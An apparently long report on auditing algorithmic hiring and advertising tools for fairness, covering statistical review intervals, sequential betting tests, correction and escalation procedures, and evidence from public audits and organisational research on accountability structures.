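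This calculation assumes that the review finds the fault, and short intervals make that less likely because they hold fewer cases. Suppose the tool now selects 50% of one group and 40% of another. The reviewer wants 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the gap, using a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of people she needs in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

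The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If 100 people from each group apply every month, she needs almost four months of data. Detecting a gap half as large, 50% against 45%, would take more than 15 months.

| Interval | Average wait | Decisions affected, if the review finds the fault | People per group | Chance of detecting 50% against 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 0.5 months | 1,500 | 100 | 29% |
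| Quarter | 1.5 months | 2,500 | 300 | 69% |
| Year | 6 months | 7,000 | 1,200 | Over 99% |

The last column assumes that the fault was present throughout the interval. A reviewer who meets every quarter should calculate the gap over both the latest quarter and the past year. The full year of data makes old faults easier to detect but new ones harder. If the gap opened three months ago, nine months of equal treatment dilute it to 2.5 percentage points in the yearly figure, and the chance of detecting it is about 23%, compared with 69% using the latest quarter alone.

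Smaller employers have more trouble detecting gaps. With the retailer's 400 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, even a year's data would give only about a 43% chance of detecting a gap of this size. Reviewing more often cannot solve this, so the retailer has to rely more on other evidence, such as paired tests with changed names and recruiters' reading of rejected CVs.

Reviews after an update also run short of data. The natural method is to run the old and new versions on the same people and compare the gaps. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, simulated 2,000 such audits, each covering ten periods of 1,250 people. They counted an audit as conclusive if it could show whether the gap had changed by more than half a percentage point. With one standard way of calculating uncertainty, only 81 audits were conclusive, and three of those were wrong. A second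 method, applied to the same data, gave 419 conclusive results, of which 43 were wrong. Of those 43, 13 wrongly found that the update had reduced the gap. A vendor who tries both methods and reports the more decisive one could therefore mislead its customers without falsifying anything. Ceross and Zhu recommend stating in advance how large a change counts, and reporting each group's results separately, since a gap can shrink because the better-treated group is doing worse.

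### Looking often without false alarms

Suppose the large employer runs a separate test on new data every month. If the tool is fair, each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Checking more often raises that chance. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that a team that checks daily at this level will almost certainly see false alarms within a year. When Li reran an ordinary test after every new observation, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed. People who have investigated several false alarms may well ignore a real one.

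One remedy is to make every test stricter. If the employer divides the 5% among its twelve tests, the risk of a false alarm over the year stays below 5%. But the chance that a given month's test detects a gap between 50% and 40% falls from 29% to about 7%.

Sequential tests avoid much of this loss by accumulating evidence from one look to the next. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, applied a recent form of them to fairness. They describe the test as a series of bets by someone who doubts that the tool is fair. She starts with £1. Before each pair of decisions, one from each group, she stakes part of her money on group A doing better. If she stakes 20%, the result changes her money as follows:

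- The tool forwards only the applicant from group A: she multiplies her money by 1.2.
- The tool forwards only the applicant from group B: she multiplies it by 0.8.
- The tool forwards both or neither: her money stays the same.

If the tool selects both groups at the same rate, the first two results are equally likely, and no betting strategy makes money on average. She could still get lucky, but by Ville's inequality, the probability that her money ever reaches £20 is at most one in 20. The employer can therefore check her total after every pair and raise the alarm as soon as it reaches £20. The risk of a false alarm over the whole life of the tool is at most 5%, however often the employer checks.

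If the true rates are 50% and 40%, she needs about 300 pairs on average, or three months' data for the large employer. If the second group's rate drops to 20%, she needs only about 30 pairs with a larger stake, or less than two weeks' data. Quarterly reviews would usually take longer to find a gap that large. These are best cases, because she doesn't know beforehand which group is doing worse or how much to stake. With Chugg and colleagues' method, she learns this from earlier results, which takes time.

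The researchers tried the betting method on credit, census and health insurance data. Ordinary tests repeated on successive batches produced far too many false alarms, and correcting them for repetition made them slow to detect unfairness. For a given rate of false alarms, betting almost always detected the unfair models soonest. It also worked when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. One version of the method has a tolerance, so the bettor profits only from differences larger than an agreed size.

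The basic test works less well when a fault starts long after launch, because a bettor who has played since launch may have little money left by then. Nobody knows when a fault will start, so in newer research Farran sets aside part of the original £1 for a new bettor at every observation and adds up all their winnings. Late starters get very small shares, so later changes need stronger evidence. A bettor who starts at the hundredth observation would have to multiply her share by about 200,000 to raise the alarm alone. Farran's monitor checks whether a model's predictions still match outcomes, not whether groups differ, and it reacts only to change. A similar monitor for fairness would miss unfairness that had stayed constant since launch.

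Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, measured how many cases a sequential audit needs when the tolerance is five percentage points. For models that predicted income, a 17-point gap in selection rates took about 200 cases to establish. A nine-point gap took more than 2,300, and over a quarter of those audits reached no conclusion within the limit of 4,000. When the gap was instead in how often the models recognised high earners in each group, and was about eight points, 70% to 80% of audits were undecided. A single test on all the available cases gave the right answer in at least 95% of runs. Sequential testing therefore works very well for finding large faults early, but an organisation whose tool is close to the tolerance still needs a scheduled review with plenty of data.

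An alarm also gives a reviewer less information than an estimate. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) develops monitors that continually update a range for the size of a gap, and with high probability all the ranges contain the true value. A reviewer can compare the current range with the organisation's usual thresholds on any date.

### A rule for setting the interval

The interval should depend on how much harm a wrong decision does, how many decisions the tool makes and how quickly things change. The delay calculation can combine all three. Let *H* be the number of decisions by a faulty tool that the organisation will accept in an average year, *V* the number of decisions a month, *F* the number of faults it expects in a year, and *R* the months a repair takes. If the reviews are *T* months apart, each fault affects *V* × (*T* ÷ 2 + *R*) decisions. Setting the year's total equal to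 *H* gives

*T* = 2 × (*H* ÷ (*F* × *V*) − *R*)

| System | *H* | *V* | *F* | *R* | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | 400 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 6 months |
| Hiring tool with frequent updates | 400 | 100 | 2 | 1 | 2 months |
| Shift-allocation software | 40,000 | 20,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 months |

*H* is the amount of harm the retailer will accept, and it should be small where a wrong decision is serious or hard to reverse. A lost job offer matters more than an unpopular shift, so the retailer accepts far fewer lost offers. Choosing *H* is a moral judgement, and the review board should make it because a tool's owner benefits from a high figure. Once the board has set *H* for each kind of decision, two divisions with similar tools will get similar review intervals.

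The formula sometimes gives zero or a negative number. If the retailer would accept only 100 affected decisions from the hiring tool, a month-long repair is enough time to reach that limit, however often the retailer reviews the tool. The retailer then needs a quicker remedy, such as having recruiters read every CV while the vendor works on the fault.

The interval between reviews also has to contain enough cases. If it doesn't, the retailer should keep the scheduled date but run a sequential test across reviews, so that each one adds to the evidence from the last. Events such as a new version should still trigger a review between scheduled dates. The interval can restart after a full triggered review, but it should not restart after a check of one complaint.

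*F* is the hardest number to estimate, especially for a new tool, which has no record of faults. The retailer could begin by assuming two faults a year and lower the figure only after reviews with enough data to have found a fault. A maximum interval of one year is sensible because the formula can produce intervals of several years for a tool that seems stable. If the hiring tool develops two faults in a year when the retailer had expected one, the next review comes after two months instead of six, even if the owner thinks the problem is over.

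## From a finding to a correction

A review helps applicants only if someone acts on the result. Chaturvedi and colleagues write that deployments of language models routinely lack a defined process for correction and redress. Without one, an organisation can record a finding and leave the tool unchanged.

The retailer has already come close to this. Its internal auditor found that recruiters in two offices never read the CVs below the hiring tool's cut-off, although compliance had accepted an email from the head of recruitment saying that they did.

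### One finding from start to finish

The auditor enters the finding in a corrections log the same day, with the access records as evidence. Over six months, the tool placed 160 applicants to those two offices below the cut-off, 60 of them aged 40 or over. She keeps what she saw separate from any explanation, because nobody knows yet whether the recruiters ignored the condition or never heard about it.

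The compliance officer then grades the finding's severity. He considers how many people the fault affects, how much each of them loses, whether the retailer can make it up to them, and whether the fault is still happening. The grade determines the deadlines, on a scale that the review board approved in advance:

| Severity | Example | Protect applicants within | Repair within |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Staff or software are wrongly turning people away now | 2 working days | 30 days |
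| Medium | An impact ratio below 0.8 that chance could explain | 10 working days | 90 days |
| Low | A missing document that affects no decisions | Not needed | 180 days |

He grades this finding high. The product manager owns the tool, so she is accountable for the correction, although the head of recruitment will have to do much of the work. If owners graded their own findings or negotiated each deadline, the most persuasive managers would get the most time.

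The two offices are still rejecting people, so interim protection comes before the repair. From the next day, they send no rejection until a recruiter elsewhere has read the CV. Recruiters in the other three offices forward about one in eight of the CVs they read below the cut-off, so around 20 of the 160 earlier applicants probably missed an interview. The retailer has someone read all 160 CVs and, because the original jobs are filled, offers the strongest applicants an interview for the next suitable vacancy.

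The product manager traces the fault to an old version of the recruitment software, which hides CVs below the cut-off unless the user changes a filter. The IT department removes the filter and stops recruiters from rejecting anyone whose CV they haven't opened. She reports the repair as finished on day 28.

Two months later, the compliance officer retests. According to the log, recruiters in the two offices have opened all 50 CVs that fell below the cut-off since the repair but forwarded only one. At the other offices' rate, they would have forwarded about six, and the chance of their forwarding one or none would be only about 1 in 100. Unless these offices receive weaker CVs, their recruiters are probably opening the files just to get past the block. If the officer had checked only whether recruiters opened the CVs, he would have closed the finding.

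He sends it back. The product manager cannot close the finding herself, because she gains from a clean record. Another email from the head of recruitment would not be enough, because closure requires data that the person responsible for the repair did not select. The auditor does not close the finding, since she will later check a sample of closed findings and should not check her own decisions.

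### When a deadline passes

The failed retest does not extend the deadline, because otherwise an owner could keep a finding open for years with a series of weak repairs. The hiring tool's finding is therefore already overdue, and the log alerts the product manager's director. If nothing changes within two weeks, the log alerts an executive, and two weeks after that, the board's audit committee. The alerts are automatic because a compliance officer may put off deciding whether to report a colleague.

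Escalation has an effect only if it passes a decision to someone more senior, but often it just copies more senior people into the same email. The director has to provide what the repair lacks, restrict the tool, suspend it, or grant an extension in writing with a reason and a new date. In this case the recruiters say they have no time to read the extra CVs, a problem the director can fix but the product manager could not.

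The retailer also has to decide what happens if nobody responds. In most organisations the tool keeps running, so delay suits anyone who wants to keep using it. The retailer could reverse this for high-severity findings, so that the tool stops sorting CVs after the last deadline unless an executive signs an order to continue. This rule covers cases where the owner could stop the tool but doesn't want to. But recruiters working through every CV in a hurry may be no fairer than the software, so the retailer should try out the manual process before it needs it.

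### Accepting a disparity that remains

Some gaps will remain after every reasonable repair. Someone must then decide whether the retailer can accept them. That person should not be the tool's owner or the reviewer, who would have to judge her own decision at the next review. For a hiring tool, an executive responsible for recruitment across the company would be suitable, and would decide after reading the review board's written opinion.

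The executive's reasons for accepting the gap should include its size and uncertainty, whom it disadvantages, why the job needs the criterion that causes it, and which alternatives the retailer tried. For example, the vendor might explain that its model gives higher scores for experience with a particular brand of till, which older people returning to work often lack. This would be a poor reason to accept the gap because new staff learn the till in two days, whereas a legal requirement for a pharmacy licence would be a good one.

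Cost can be a legitimate reason to refuse a correction, but the executive should have to state it. The lower cut-off would have given recruiters 212 more CVs to read in a year, or about 18 hours of work at five minutes each. To refuse the change as too expensive, an executive would have had to sign a document that included that figure.

Every decision to accept a gap needs an expiry date, because a new version of the tool may make a repair possible. The board should also keep all these decisions in one list. If it let the warehouse division keep a gap that it told the shops to fix, the list will make the difference easy to see, and the board can explain or correct it.

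### Rewards for finding problems, and for not finding them

A product manager whose targets include a launch date hurts her own results by reporting a fault, and the applicants who benefit won't know she reported it. One remedy is to include time for repairs in the release plan, so that a finding does not automatically make the launch late. Another is to count a launch towards her bonus only after someone else has closed every high-severity finding.

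Rewarding managers for having few open findings would encourage them to report fewer, dispute the grades and close cases early. The retailer would do better to measure how quickly affected people are protected and how many closed findings pass a later spot check. A rise in reported findings can be a good sign in the first year, when staff have just started looking for problems.

Junior staff who raise a finding risk more than a bonus, so anyone, including contractors, should be able to enter one in the log without their manager's approval, and nobody should be able to delete it. US law prohibits employers from retaliating against people who oppose unlawful discrimination, and the EU AI Act extends EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it. Neither law does much to protect an analyst whose employer lets their contract expire. The retailer can check a year later whether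 people who raised findings have had smaller pay rises, fewer promotions or fewer contract renewals than their colleagues.

### Whether to put findings in writing

Company lawyers sometimes advise staff not to record fairness problems. Their concern is reasonable, because the other side in a US lawsuit can usually demand internal documents, and a dated report of a fairness gap shows that the company knew about it. Under federal age-discrimination law, a wilful violation can double an award of back pay. A company that investigates carefully may therefore give its opponents better evidence than a competitor that never investigated would.

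Leaving findings unrecorded protects a company less than it seems to. The applicants' records still exist, and the other side's expert can calculate selection rates from them. A disparate-impact claim does not depend on intent. In age cases, wilfulness covers reckless disregard of the law as well as knowledge, so deliberately avoiding a test may not help. Without a record of its findings, the company also loses its evidence that it found the problem and fixed it promptly. The most damaging document is a finding that no one acted on, which is a better reason to set deadlines for corrections than to stop recording findings.

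Legal privilege offers a partial compromise. A company can withhold its lawyers' advice on whether a gap is unlawful, but it generally cannot withhold the underlying facts just because it sent them to a lawyer. The retailer could therefore keep the legal opinion separate and record the counts, the repair and the retest in the ordinary log. If it runs the whole review through its lawyers instead, the board and the owner may never see enough to correct anything.

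The law can also reward correction. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that voluntarily tests itself and acts on what it finds can keep the results of some tests out of a discrimination case. The protection covers only tests that produce new information, such as sending in mock borrowers. It doesn't cover statistical analysis of existing loan files, which is how most reviewers would examine a scoring model.

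Failing to test a model for bias can itself lead to a legal claim. In July 2025 Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, who alleged that it had not tested its AI underwriting models for disparate impact. One input was the average default rate at an applicant's college, which allegedly put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The settlement required Earnest to adopt written policies, fair-lending tests and internal controls for its models, and to report regularly to the attorney general. These requirements concern procedures and do not show whether Black and Hispanic borrowers have since received better terms.

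### Face classifiers after a public audit

Publicity can also pressure a company to correct a product. In 2017, Gender Shades tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. All three misclassified women with darker skin far more often than men with lighter skin. The researchers sent the companies the results privately in December 2017 and publicly named the companies in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after the private notice, Microsoft after 189 days and the Chinese company Face++ after 190.

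*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not named. The gap in the table is the difference between each product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
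| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Amazon (not named) | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos (not named) | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three named companies. In 2018, the error rates for the same group were 31.4% at Amazon and 22.5% at Kairos.

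The improvement at the named companies is real and large, but it does not prove the common claim that being named made companies improve faster. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they might have improved just as much from a worse start. The researchers also picked those two deliberately, Amazon because police were using its software and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. Kairos had therefore felt some of the same pressure without being named. All three named companies might have been planning updates anyway, though the timing makes it hard to believe that the audit had no influence.

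The retest also covered only one task, on one set of photographs. A company can fix the fault that an auditor measured and leave a similar one in a related task. In 2019 NIST examined 189 algorithms, many of them built to check whether two photographs show the same person. It found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

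IBM's own retest shows why the method has to stay the same. The company reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the outside researchers found about 17%. IBM had counted only the cases in which its software was more than 99% confident. Anyone checking whether a problem has been fixed should repeat the test that found it before trying a different one.

### Meta's housing advertisements

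A court settlement can impose a numerical target and a deadline. The Justice Department reached one with Meta in June 2022, nearly six years after ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans. Over those years ProPublica and others kept finding problems while the company pledged to fix them.

The government alleged that Meta's software showed housing advertisements to some groups more than others, even when the advertiser had targeted everyone. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied any wrongdoing. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, which the Justice Department describes as the legal maximum at the time. Prosecutors also said they would resume the lawsuit if the software did not change enough, a threat that probably mattered more than the penalty to a company of Meta's size.

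Meta built what it calls the Variance Reduction System. The system compares the mix of people who see an advertisement with the mix who could have seen it, and measures the difference as a "variance". If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, but men receive 40% of the views and women 60%, then

variance = ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, or 10%

The system then raises or lowers the advertisement's bids in the automatic auctions that decide what each person sees. Meta does not ask users their race, so it estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

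In January 2023 the Justice Department announced targets for the share of housing advertisements that must stay within a given variance. Meta had until the end of that year to meet the targets for 10% variance. The consultancy Guidehouse checked the figures every four months. The table, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), covers advertisements with more than 1,000 views.

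| Share of advertisements within the limit | Target | May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, but it had proposed and paid the reviewer, Guidehouse, subject to the government's consent. Guidehouse tested Meta's method of calculation on artificial data, then recalculated the real results from totals that Meta supplied. Its figures matched Meta's exactly, which is good evidence that Meta's arithmetic was correct but weaker evidence that the totals were accurate.

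Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta’s Ad Delivery*, ran the first fully independent test by buying advertisements. They placed 36 pairs of identical advertisements, for products such as golf and insurance, and declared one of each pair as housing, which turned the system on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The advertisements in each pair differed only in that declaration and in their audiences, which were separate but similar, so this is much stronger evidence of cause than a before-and-after comparison.

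On average, advertisements with the system on reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12% more per person reached. A housing advertiser with a fixed budget would therefore inform fewer people about a vacant flat. The researchers also tried splitting the budget between groups. This reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost, so the loss was avoidable.

Imana and colleagues also found gaps in the settlement's targets. The targets are based on views rather than people, so showing an advertisement once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. They also give every advertisement the same weight, however many people see it. Using data on political advertising, the researchers calculated that Meta could exempt about 79% of all views from the limit by leaving out the largest 19% of advertisements, which the 10% target for race allows. They did not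 show that Meta had done this, but a reviewer could check whether it had.

The settlement covered only housing. Meta voluntarily extended the system to US job and credit advertisements, as it had said it would in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023). Imana and colleagues tested the extension with an advertisement for a hair product. Without the system, 60–65% of the advertisement's views went to Black users. That share fell to 43–44% when the advertisement was declared as housing, close to the researchers' estimate of the Black share of the eligible audience. It fell only to 55–60% when the advertisement was declared as a job or credit advertisement. The test covered one advertisement on three audiences, but it suggests that Meta corrected much less with the same system where no court had set a target.

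The settlement's term was due to end on 27 June 2026, according to a letter to the court from the federal prosecutors Williams, Blain and colleagues (2023). Unless the parties extended it, Meta has had no duty under the settlement since that date to meet the targets or report its results. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviews but has no figures for the final 22 months of the term.

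### Feedback to doctors and nurses

The largest body of trials on whether findings lead to correction comes from health care, not AI. In "audit and feedback", someone measures how often doctors or nurses follow recommended practice, for example in prescribing, and shows them the result. The 2025 update of the Cochrane review *Audit and feedback*, by Ivers and colleagues, includes 292 randomised trials.

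Feedback raised the share of cases in which professionals followed the recommendation by an average of 6.2 percentage points. The median gain was 2.7 points, and about a quarter of the results showed no gain. Telling people about a problem therefore usually helps only a little.

Gains were larger when professionals started from a low level and when the feedback concerned their own work instead of their team's. Gains were also larger when the feedback compared professionals with the best performers or a benchmark, came through a respected colleague, and included an action plan. Most of this evidence comes from comparing different trials, so the trials with action plans may have differed in other ways. Surprisingly, repeated feedback was associated with smaller gains, possibly because organisers persist longest with the problems that are hardest to fix.

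These trials are most relevant to the part of a correction that depends on people's habits, as in the two offices where recruiters open CVs without considering them. The director could show each recruiter their own forwarding rate beside the best office's, and agree with them on a set hour each week for reading CVs. Feedback cannot fix a fault inside the vendor's model, which needs an engineer.

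## Policy statements compared with accountability structures: evidence from organisations

Owners, boards, reviews and retests take more staff time than a published promise. They are worth that time only if they make decisions fairer than the promise would on its own. Most of the research on this concerns human decisions: how people respond to codes of ethics, whom employers promote, and how much they pay.

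### What a code of ethics changes

The ACM, a professional association for computing, intends its code of ethics to be a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it is in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of it. The rest learned only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then chose what to do in 11 situations, many taken from dilemmas that developers had posted online.

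Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' decisions in any situation. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software detected emissions tests and cut a car's pollution only during the tests. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 21 (43%) agreed to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 (38%) who had not.

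The groups were too small to rule out a useful effect. On the Volkswagen question, the true effect on professionals could plausibly be anything from a 13-point fall in willingness to a 24-point rise. The control group also had a statement of its own, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a vague one. A control group with no statement might have chosen worse.

Knowing about the Volkswagen scandal seemed to influence students more than the code of ethics did. None of the 19 students who recognised the story would have written the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest helping developers to see how their own decisions resemble notorious ones. However, the study did not randomly assign students to know the story, and those who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

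Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give a mixed picture of codes in general. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) separated having a code from enforcing it. After accounting for other influences, it detected no effect from merely having a code, but people made fewer unethical choices where the organisation enforced one. Several influences also predicted people's behaviour better than they predicted stated intentions, so a questionnaire that records only intentions, like the one McNamara and colleagues used, might understate a code's effect at work.

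Schell-Busey's (2009) meta-analysis, *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, reached a more favourable conclusion, finding benefits from codes themselves as well as from enforcement and top management support. *Toward Effective Codes* (2011) examined a code's content, how often and how well the organisation communicated it, and whether senior and local managers built it into their work. Together with the existence of a code, these factors explained 32% of the variation in observed unethical behaviour. This is a substantial share, but employers that take a code seriously probably differ in other ways too.

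### When a statement makes people less careful

A promise of fairness can also reassure people who should be looking for problems. Dobbin, Schrage and Kalev (2015), in *Rage against the Iron Cage*, cite half a dozen experiments by Kaiser and colleagues on this effect. After white people and men learned that an employer had anti-discrimination practices, they became less likely to notice discrimination and judged people who complained of it more harshly.

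In experiments by Emilio Castilla and Stephen Benard, people with management experience divided bonuses among employees of an imaginary company. When the company's stated values stressed merit, they gave a man a larger bonus than a woman with an equally good record. MIT Sloan's *When Fair Goes Foul* presents this result as a warning that poorly designed merit policies can backfire. People who feel the company has already dealt with bias may check their own judgement less.

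At the retailer, a recruiter who suspects that the hiring tool is screening out older people could get the same reaction from colleagues, who point to the published principles and assume that somebody has tested the tool.

### Thirty-two years of data from 708 workplaces

In 1935 the president of General Electric, Gerard Swope, declared that there would be "no discrimination by foremen, superintendents, or any executives" on grounds of race or creed. According to Dobbin and Kalev's *Why Firms Need Diversity Managers and Task Forces*, the company set up an equal opportunity department only in 1968. It is hard to tell from one company's history what the department added to the declaration, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had been passed and much else had changed in the meantime.

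Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, followed 708 private US workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Large employers had to report the race and sex of their staff by type of job to the government every year. The researchers combined these reports with a survey of which diversity programmes each workplace had adopted and when. Dobbin and Kalev (2007), in *The Architecture of Inclusion*, published detailed estimates from the same data, which cover a median of 25 years per workplace.

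The researchers used a fixed-effects model, which compares each workplace with itself in other years. This removes the influence of anything about a workplace that stays the same, such as a long-standing culture. Suppose one workplace had always promoted more women than another, and later set up a diversity committee. In a simple comparison of workplaces with and without committees, that earlier difference would look like an effect of the committee. The model also removes the influence of changes that affected every workplace in a given year, and adjusts for many known influences that varied over time.

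The estimates are changes in log odds. If two of a workplace's 100 managers are Black women, the odds that a manager is a Black woman are 2 to 98. An estimate of 0.242 means the programme multiplied those odds by e^0.242, or about 1.27, which would raise the share from 2% to about 2.5%. The proportional gain is large, but it amounts to only about one more Black woman in every 200 managers.

In the table, an asterisk marks an estimate that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

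| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | 0.175* | 0.242* | 0.114* | −0.081* |
| Diversity staff | 0.104* | 0.123* | 0.128* | −0.055 |
| Affirmative action plan | 0.086* | 0.005 | 0.039* | −0.078* |
| Mentoring | −0.004 | 0.213* | 0.037 | −0.011 |
| Networking | 0.080* | 0.012 | −0.096* | −0.083* |
| Rating managers on diversity | 0.061* | −0.027 | −0.081* | 0.028 |
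| Diversity training | −0.001 | −0.066* | 0.031 | −0.038 |

Committees and dedicated staff were the only measures followed by gains for white women, Black women and Black men alike. The committees usually consisted of department heads, who looked for causes of inequality, proposed remedies they could carry out in their own departments, and monitored the results. Dobbin and Kalev note that a committee costs less than a full-time specialist and conclude that it works better, but the estimates clearly support that conclusion only for Black women. For white women the difference is within the margin of error, and for Black men the specialist did slightly better.

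An affirmative action plan is much more than a policy statement. From 1971, the government required larger federal contractors to analyse their workforce every year, set goals and timetables, and make a member of staff responsible, though not necessarily full-time. Some employers without federal contracts also wrote plans, and some contractors failed to. The table shows that some structures were followed by larger gains than others, but it has no row for a policy statement alone, so it only indirectly supports the claim that structures do better than statements.

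Diversity training is closer to a policy statement, because it tells managers how to behave without checking whether they do. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* reports that training, ratings, networking and mentoring all had better effects in organisations that had also made someone responsible for diversity. The retailer might see the same pattern if it trained its recruiters to consider older applicants. The effect of the training is more likely to last if someone then checks which applicants they forward.

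The chapter that recounts General Electric's history reports later work on a larger sample of 816 workplaces. About seven years after the average workplace set up a committee, white women held about 23% of management jobs instead of 20%. Committees also raised the shares of Black, Hispanic and Asian-American managers of both sexes. Results for affirmative action plans were less stable. Earlier estimates showed gains for white women and Black men, while later ones showed gains for white and Black women.

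The fixed-effects model cannot separate the effects of two changes that happen together. A new chief executive who wants more women in management might set up a committee and start promoting women in the same year, and the committee's estimated effect would then include those promotions. The workplaces also had to reconstruct the dates of programmes going back three decades, and some dates were probably wrong, which usually makes a real effect look smaller.

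### When government reviews stopped working as well

The same data show what can happen when an organisation keeps reviewing but changes how it reviews. The US Labor Department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP) checked whether government contractors gave people equal opportunities. Dobbin and Kalev estimated the effect of a workplace's first review by when it took place, this time using 814 workplaces.

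| First review | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s (before 1981) | 0.296* | 0.162* | 0.249* |
| 1981 to 1992 | 0.075* | −0.039 | 0.045 |
| 1993 to 2002 | 0.048 | 0.031 | 0.020 |

They attribute this to changes in the reviews themselves. In the 1970s, inspectors examined how an employer advertised jobs, assessed applicants and made promotions, then asked for specific, lasting changes. They also passed on practices that had worked for other employers. From 1981, the Reagan administration carried out more reviews with fewer staff and fewer sanctions. Each review became quicker and less intrusive, and inspectors stopped passing on successful practices.

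Enforcement of any kind might have had more effect in the 1970s, when few women and Black men were managers and there was more room for improvement. Dobbin and Kalev checked this by running the same analysis on discrimination lawsuits. Workplaces first sued in the 1970s did not gain more than those first sued later, which makes the researchers' explanation more convincing. But inspectors may still have chosen different kinds of workplaces in different decades.

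Across the whole period, each later review was followed by small gains for Black women and Black men, on top of any effect of the first. The government rarely barred a company from federal contracts, the most serious step it could take, so Dobbin and Kalev regard the review itself as the real sanction. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind these reviews.

A company that doubles the number of its AI reviews without adding reviewers may repeat the experience of the 1980s. In a year, the retailer's compliance officer could review 20 tools by reading a summary of each, which would look better in an annual report, or 10 by examining test results and requiring changes.

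### Why rating managers can backfire

Some employers in the table of diversity programmes rated managers on diversity in their performance evaluations. This was followed by only a small gain for white women, no detectable change for Black women and a loss for Black men. The result is awkward for the case for accountability, because these ratings seem to give managers both a duty and a consequence.

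Dobbin and colleagues suggest that managers resist rules that take decisions away from them. They studied 816 workplaces and distinguished four kinds of personnel reform. One kind involves managers in promoting diversity, for example by sending them to recruit at colleges with many Black students. A second restricts managers' choices through job tests, performance ratings or grievance procedures. A third makes vacancies and decisions visible to more people, and a fourth adds monitoring by specialists or regulators. They expected restrictions to reduce diversity and the other three kinds to increase it. They conclude that some popular reforms activate the discrimination they are supposed to prevent, while some of the most effective ones remain rare.

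Managers have found many ways around formal procedures. At the meatpacking company Swift in the 1950s, white managers told Black workers they had failed a promotion test without scoring it, then promoted white workers who had not taken it. In a more recent Ohio case, managers who had rejected a Black equipment operator testified that they scored a multiple-choice test subjectively and that company policy was to destroy the papers afterwards. In both cases, the employer had a formal procedure but nobody checked how managers used it.

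The statistical evidence for resistance is less direct. Dobbin and colleagues say they could not observe managers rebelling and saw only that workforces changed in the pattern their theory predicted. Other explanations could fit the same pattern. For example, a performance rating might reduce diversity because the raters are biased, even if nobody resents filling in the form.

### When having to justify a decision improves it

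Interviews at 89 employers in four US regions suggest that diversity staff made managers explain their choices, which ratings did not do. A diversity chief at an electronics company near Boston told Dobbin and Kalev that she kept asking managers "why this person, why not that person?" A line manager at a food company described having to explain why he had hired none of six women available as delivery drivers. There might be good reasons, he said, but having to give them "keeps you fairly honest". His account is useful because diversity staff have an interest in believing that their questions work.

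Experiments show the same effect under some conditions. In 1983 the psychologist Philip Tetlock gave people the evidence from a murder case in different orders. People who did not have to justify their verdict gave too much weight to what they read first, as did people who were told only after reading the evidence that they would have to justify it. Those who were told beforehand avoided the error, so having to explain themselves changed how people read the evidence but did not correct opinions they had already formed.

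Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999. They concluded that people think more carefully and self-critically if they know before forming an opinion that they will have to justify it, and if the audience meets several conditions:

- They do not know what the audience thinks.
- The audience wants an accurate answer and knows enough to judge one.
- The audience cares about how they reached the decision, not just the result.
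- They accept that the audience has a legitimate reason to ask.

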